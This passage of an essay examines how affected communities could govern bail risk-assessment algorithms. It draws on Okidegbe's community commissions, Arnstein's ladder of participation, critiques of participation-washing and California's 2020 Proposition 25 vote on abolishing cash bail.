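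In her 2024 chapter *Revisioning Algorithms as a Black Feminist Project*, Okidegbe also faults developers for relying on data from the police, courts and other criminal justice bodies and disregarding what communities know about how the system works. She suggests a "community jury", whose members would present their own knowledge several times a year and be paid for it. She told Route Fifty, in *Criminal Justice Algorithms Still Discriminate* (2023), that she also wants these communities to oversee the tools continuously. Unlike the citizens' juries in Britain, a community jury would not try to resemble the whole population.

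Her argument is strongest where a law has already settled the main question, as one had before Pennsylvania's hearings began. But those hearings kept risk scores away from judges at sentencing, so public input can prevent some harm even without a veto.

### Arnstein's ladder of participation

Okidegbe's distinction between having a say and having power goes back to American cities in the 1960s. Sherry Arnstein had advised the federal government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a programme to rebuild poor neighbourhoods. In *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (1969), she ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power residents had over the result. The right-hand column applies her ranking to a bail tool.

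| Rung | What residents can do | With a bail tool |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Run the programme | Former defendants and victims run the tool, or scrap it |
| 7. Delegated power | Outvote officials or veto their plans | They hold most seats on the board that approves the tool |
| 6. Partnership | Share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone | They and the court must agree on the cut point |
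| 5. Placation | Advise, while officials decide | They sit on an advisory panel |
| 4. Consultation | Give opinions in surveys, meetings and hearings | They testify about a draft |
| 3. Informing | Receive information | They get a leaflet about the score |
| 2. Therapy | Attend sessions meant to correct them | They attend a class on better behaviour |
| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names to a plan | They sit on a committee that approves whatever it receives |

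Arnstein describes the two lowest rungs of her ladder of citizen participation as non-participation and the next three as tokenism. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials presented a finished grant proposal to 300 residents, many of them hostile, and asked for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. The residents later won the right to prepare the plan themselves. They received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant and 11 of the 21 seats on the board that reviewed the plan.

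Philadelphia's residents got a partnership with the city by threatening to protest against its application for federal money. Their organisation received five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own planners and organisers. No plan could go to the city council until the organisation had reviewed it and the two sides had settled their differences.

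Only about fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities shared power to any significant degree. Residents had forced the issue in all of them except Cambridge, where city hall offered to share power. Residents there elected 16 of the 24 members of the programme's board, and plans needed a majority in a neighbourhood referendum.

The ladder measures power, and a body on a low rung can still improve a programme. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents needed shopping lessons because local stores overcharged them. The residents explained that these stores also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques. After this consultation, both sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead of offering lessons.

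Arnstein acknowledged that her ranking was a simplification and that views differ among officials and among poor residents. Those differences matter for risk-assessment tools because a former defendant and a crime victim from the same street might use a veto in opposite ways.

### Participation-washing

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn AI developers against "participation-washing", in which exploitative or one-sided arrangements pass for inclusion. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice.

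Participation as work includes labelling images or solving the puzzles websites use to check that a visitor is human. Developers train models on the results, often without the person's consent or payment. By extension, everyone whose arrest record helps to train a risk tool has contributed to it. *Power to the People?* (2022) objects to calling this participation, because people must know that they are participating. It also describes how large American companies adopted participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s. Consulting office workers improved the products, but it did not necessarily benefit the workers and was very unlikely to give them any power.

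Consultation usually means short projects with no lasting commitment. Sloane and colleagues note that when cities require workshops before approving a building project, the experts running the workshops may ignore what people say. Participation as justice requires long partnerships that benefit both sides. Sloane and colleagues' examples include a Brooklyn tenants' association that opposed its landlord's face recognition plan without having been invited to participate.

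Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can create just products under present economic conditions. If they are right, no form of participation would be enough, and the label could apply to every consultation a company runs. The label is more useful for telling good arrangements from bad ones. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) takes this practical approach and examines how the people who organise participation deal with differences in power.

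### Checks a reader can apply

These critiques suggest several questions to ask about any consultation on a risk tool. The answers will often be in laws, budgets and terms of reference.

- **Refusal:** Could the participants stop the tool, or only comment on it?
- **Default:** If nobody acts, does the tool go ahead or not?
- **Reply:** Did the agency have to give written reasons for rejecting advice, and by what date?
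- **Votes:** Did the people whom the tool scores have votes, or only a chance to speak?
- **Information:** Could participants see the tool, its error rates and the alternatives? New York's task force could not even get a list of the city's systems.
- **Resources:** Did participants receive pay, and could they choose their own experts?
- **Duration:** Could they reopen the question once the tool was in use?

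The Cambridge surveillance ordinance does well on refusal and default, but residents can only speak before councillors vote. Amsterdam's new council of benefit recipients is entitled to have its advice expressly weighed, but it has no veto. The power to refuse matters most where people object to having any tool, as many did in Pennsylvania and Amsterdam. Where everyone wants some system and disagrees only about its rules, as with allocating donated kidneys, a duty to reply to the public may achieve nearly as much.

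### Objections to community control

Okidegbe expects resistance to her commissions. One of the main objections Eaglin lists is that ordinary people favour harsh punishment, which risk tools are supposed to protect defendants from. New York gives some reason for concern, since its legislators ended cash bail for many lesser offences in 2019 and scaled the reform back in April 2020. But Okidegbe would draw her commissioners from communities that have suffered from both crime and imprisonment, rather than from the general public, so they would have reason to consider both harms. Some victims may still want more detention, and a commission with real power could agree with them.

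Technical reformers may object that such tools would be less accurate. Whether they would be depends on which part of the tool the commissioners change. Suppose a commission starts with the bail jury's three-to-one ratio between the two errors, which puts the line at 25 per cent, but decides that wrongly detaining a child's only carer is twice as bad as wrongly detaining anyone else. For carers the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5, and the line rises to 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40 per cent. The tool would then recommend release for a carer with a 35 per cent chance of offending and detention for anyone else with the same estimate.

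The estimates have not changed, so the tool predicts just as well as before. But removing an input such as past arrests could make the predictions worse, or make them better if arrests reflect policing more than behaviour. Okidegbe cites research suggesting that arrests often predict less accurately for Black defendants. A commission would need its own statisticians to find out which inputs have this problem.

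The rule for carers also puts other people at risk. If the estimates are right, 35 of every 100 carers with that score would offend after release, and their victims have a claim to be heard. Okidegbe's 2020 proposal would give some victims seats, but other residents, who could also become victims, would have none. Lafont's objection to binding mini-publics applies here, since these residents would have to defer to people they did not choose. Okidegbe could answer that defendants already have to defer to a formula that others chose. One compromise would require both the commission and the elected council to consent, much as Philadelphia's residents and officials had to settle their differences before a plan could proceed.

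Judges might refuse to use a tool that community members had built. This risk is not unique to Okidegbe's proposal, since Pennsylvania's judges ignored a tool from an official commission. In the 2024 chapter, she argues that community-built algorithms would have value even if officials never used them, as a statement that the system conflicts with these communities' values. Such a statement may help a political campaign, but an unused algorithm would not release anyone from jail.

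Affected people may object to using risk-assessment tools at all, because they all score a person partly on what others have done. A commission that can refuse every tool takes better account of this objection than one that can only write a formula.

Eaglin argues that the expected resistance proves Okidegbe's point, because if so many people would reject giving affected communities this power, algorithmic governance is incompatible with racial justice. This inference is hasty, since a judge committed to racial justice might still reject a community's formula because it predicts badly. Eaglin also suggests that reformers look at other ways to reduce imprisonment, a suggestion that does not depend on this argument.

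Cost is a more practical problem. Philadelphia's residents' organisation cost at least $240,000 a year, roughly $2 million at today's prices, for one part of one city. A bail commission could be smaller but would still need to pay members and experts for years. Critics of community control in Arnstein's time also complained that it was inefficient, fragmented public services and let opportunists from minority groups exploit their neighbours. Arnstein took these arguments seriously but replied that every other attempt to help the residents had failed.

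The remaining objection is that elected legislatures should decide, because voters can remove them. Arnstein reports that Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that city councils represent the community, while Adam Walinsky disputed this with the example of Bedford-Stuyvesant, a poor district of New York with 450,000 people, as many as Cincinnati. The district received no urban renewal money in the programme's first 15 years. Its residents could vote, but they made up only about 6 per cent of New York's population.

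People with bail scores are in a similar position, and in the United States a conviction can also take away their right to vote. A legislature has the better claim to set general policy, such as how much to spend on jails, but less claim to know how a wrongful detention harms the person detained.

### California's vote on Proposition 25

Voters sometimes overrule a legislature directly. In 2018 California passed a law, SB 10, to abolish cash bail, the money a defendant pays to leave jail before trial. Courts would instead have based release on a defendant's risk of missing court or endangering the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 25* (2020) describes a bitter fight over the law that pitted Democratic leaders against the bail industry, defence lawyers and some civil liberties advocates. The bail industry then collected signatures for a referendum, which suspended the law until the November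 2020 election.

A Yes vote on Proposition 25 would have put SB 10 into effect, but No won by 9,358,226 votes to 7,232,380, or 56.4 to 43.6 per cent, according to GameTimePA's *2020 California Proposition 25* (2020).

Voters could therefore say no, a power that consultations usually lack, but only to SB 10 as a whole. The law would have released people automatically after arrest for minor offences and required a risk assessment for felonies, according to a summary of the official guide by the Presley Center (2020) at the University of California, Riverside. At the first court hearing, judges would generally have released defendants unless the prosecutor asked for a detention hearing. They could have ordered detention only if, for example, no form of supervision would protect the public and ensure that the person returned to court (California Labor Federation, 2020). Judges would have used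 the risk assessments as advice and kept the final decision, according to KQED's *Californians Vote No on Replacing Cash Bail, Reject Proposition 25*.

Voters could not use the ballot to decide which tool courts should use, what it should predict, where its cut points should lie or who should oversee it. They also could not choose to abolish cash bail without adopting risk assessments, although the Los Angeles Times' *California voters to decide whether to end cash bail system* (2020) reported that critics of cash bail were divided over this point.

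A No voter could therefore want either to keep cash bail or to end it. Suppose 40 per cent of voters wanted to keep cash bail, 40 per cent wanted risk assessments and 20 per cent wanted neither. If everyone in the last group voted No, SB 10 would lose by 60 to 40, even though 60 per cent wanted to end cash bail. The official arguments, listed by UC Law SF (2020), show how mixed the two sides were. The president of the California conference of the NAACP, a national Black civil rights organisation, and the head of a crime victims' group signed the argument against SB 10. A county district attorney and the president of a mental health charity signed the argument for it.

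SPUR's *CA Prop 25*, a voter guide from a San Francisco policy group, said that SB 10 might put even more people in jail before trial and widen racial disparities, but that its defeat could make later bail reform extremely difficult. Refusing a tool leaves another system in place, and in California that was one in which poorer defendants paid a bail company or waited in jail.

The two sides also disagreed about what the result meant. In KTVU's *California retains cash bail, rejects punishment rollbacks*, the head of the American Bail Coalition called it "a generationally significant moment" for the right to bail. Robert Hertzberg, the state senator who wrote SB 10, blamed the result on the measure's position at the end of the ballot, well-funded opponents and confusion over what Yes and No meant. Even GameTimePA's results page got this wrong, stating that the proposition would write cash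 bail into the state constitution if passed. The vote totals don't show how many voters made the same mistake.

Even this vote was not necessarily final. SPUR (2020) noted before the election that California's Supreme Court was considering a case that could end cash bail whatever the voters chose. Asking voters separately whether to abolish cash bail and whether to let judges see risk scores would have revealed much more about what Californians wanted. But the referendum procedure let opponents put only the existing law to a vote, and the industry that paid for most of the campaign had no reason to want the questions separated.
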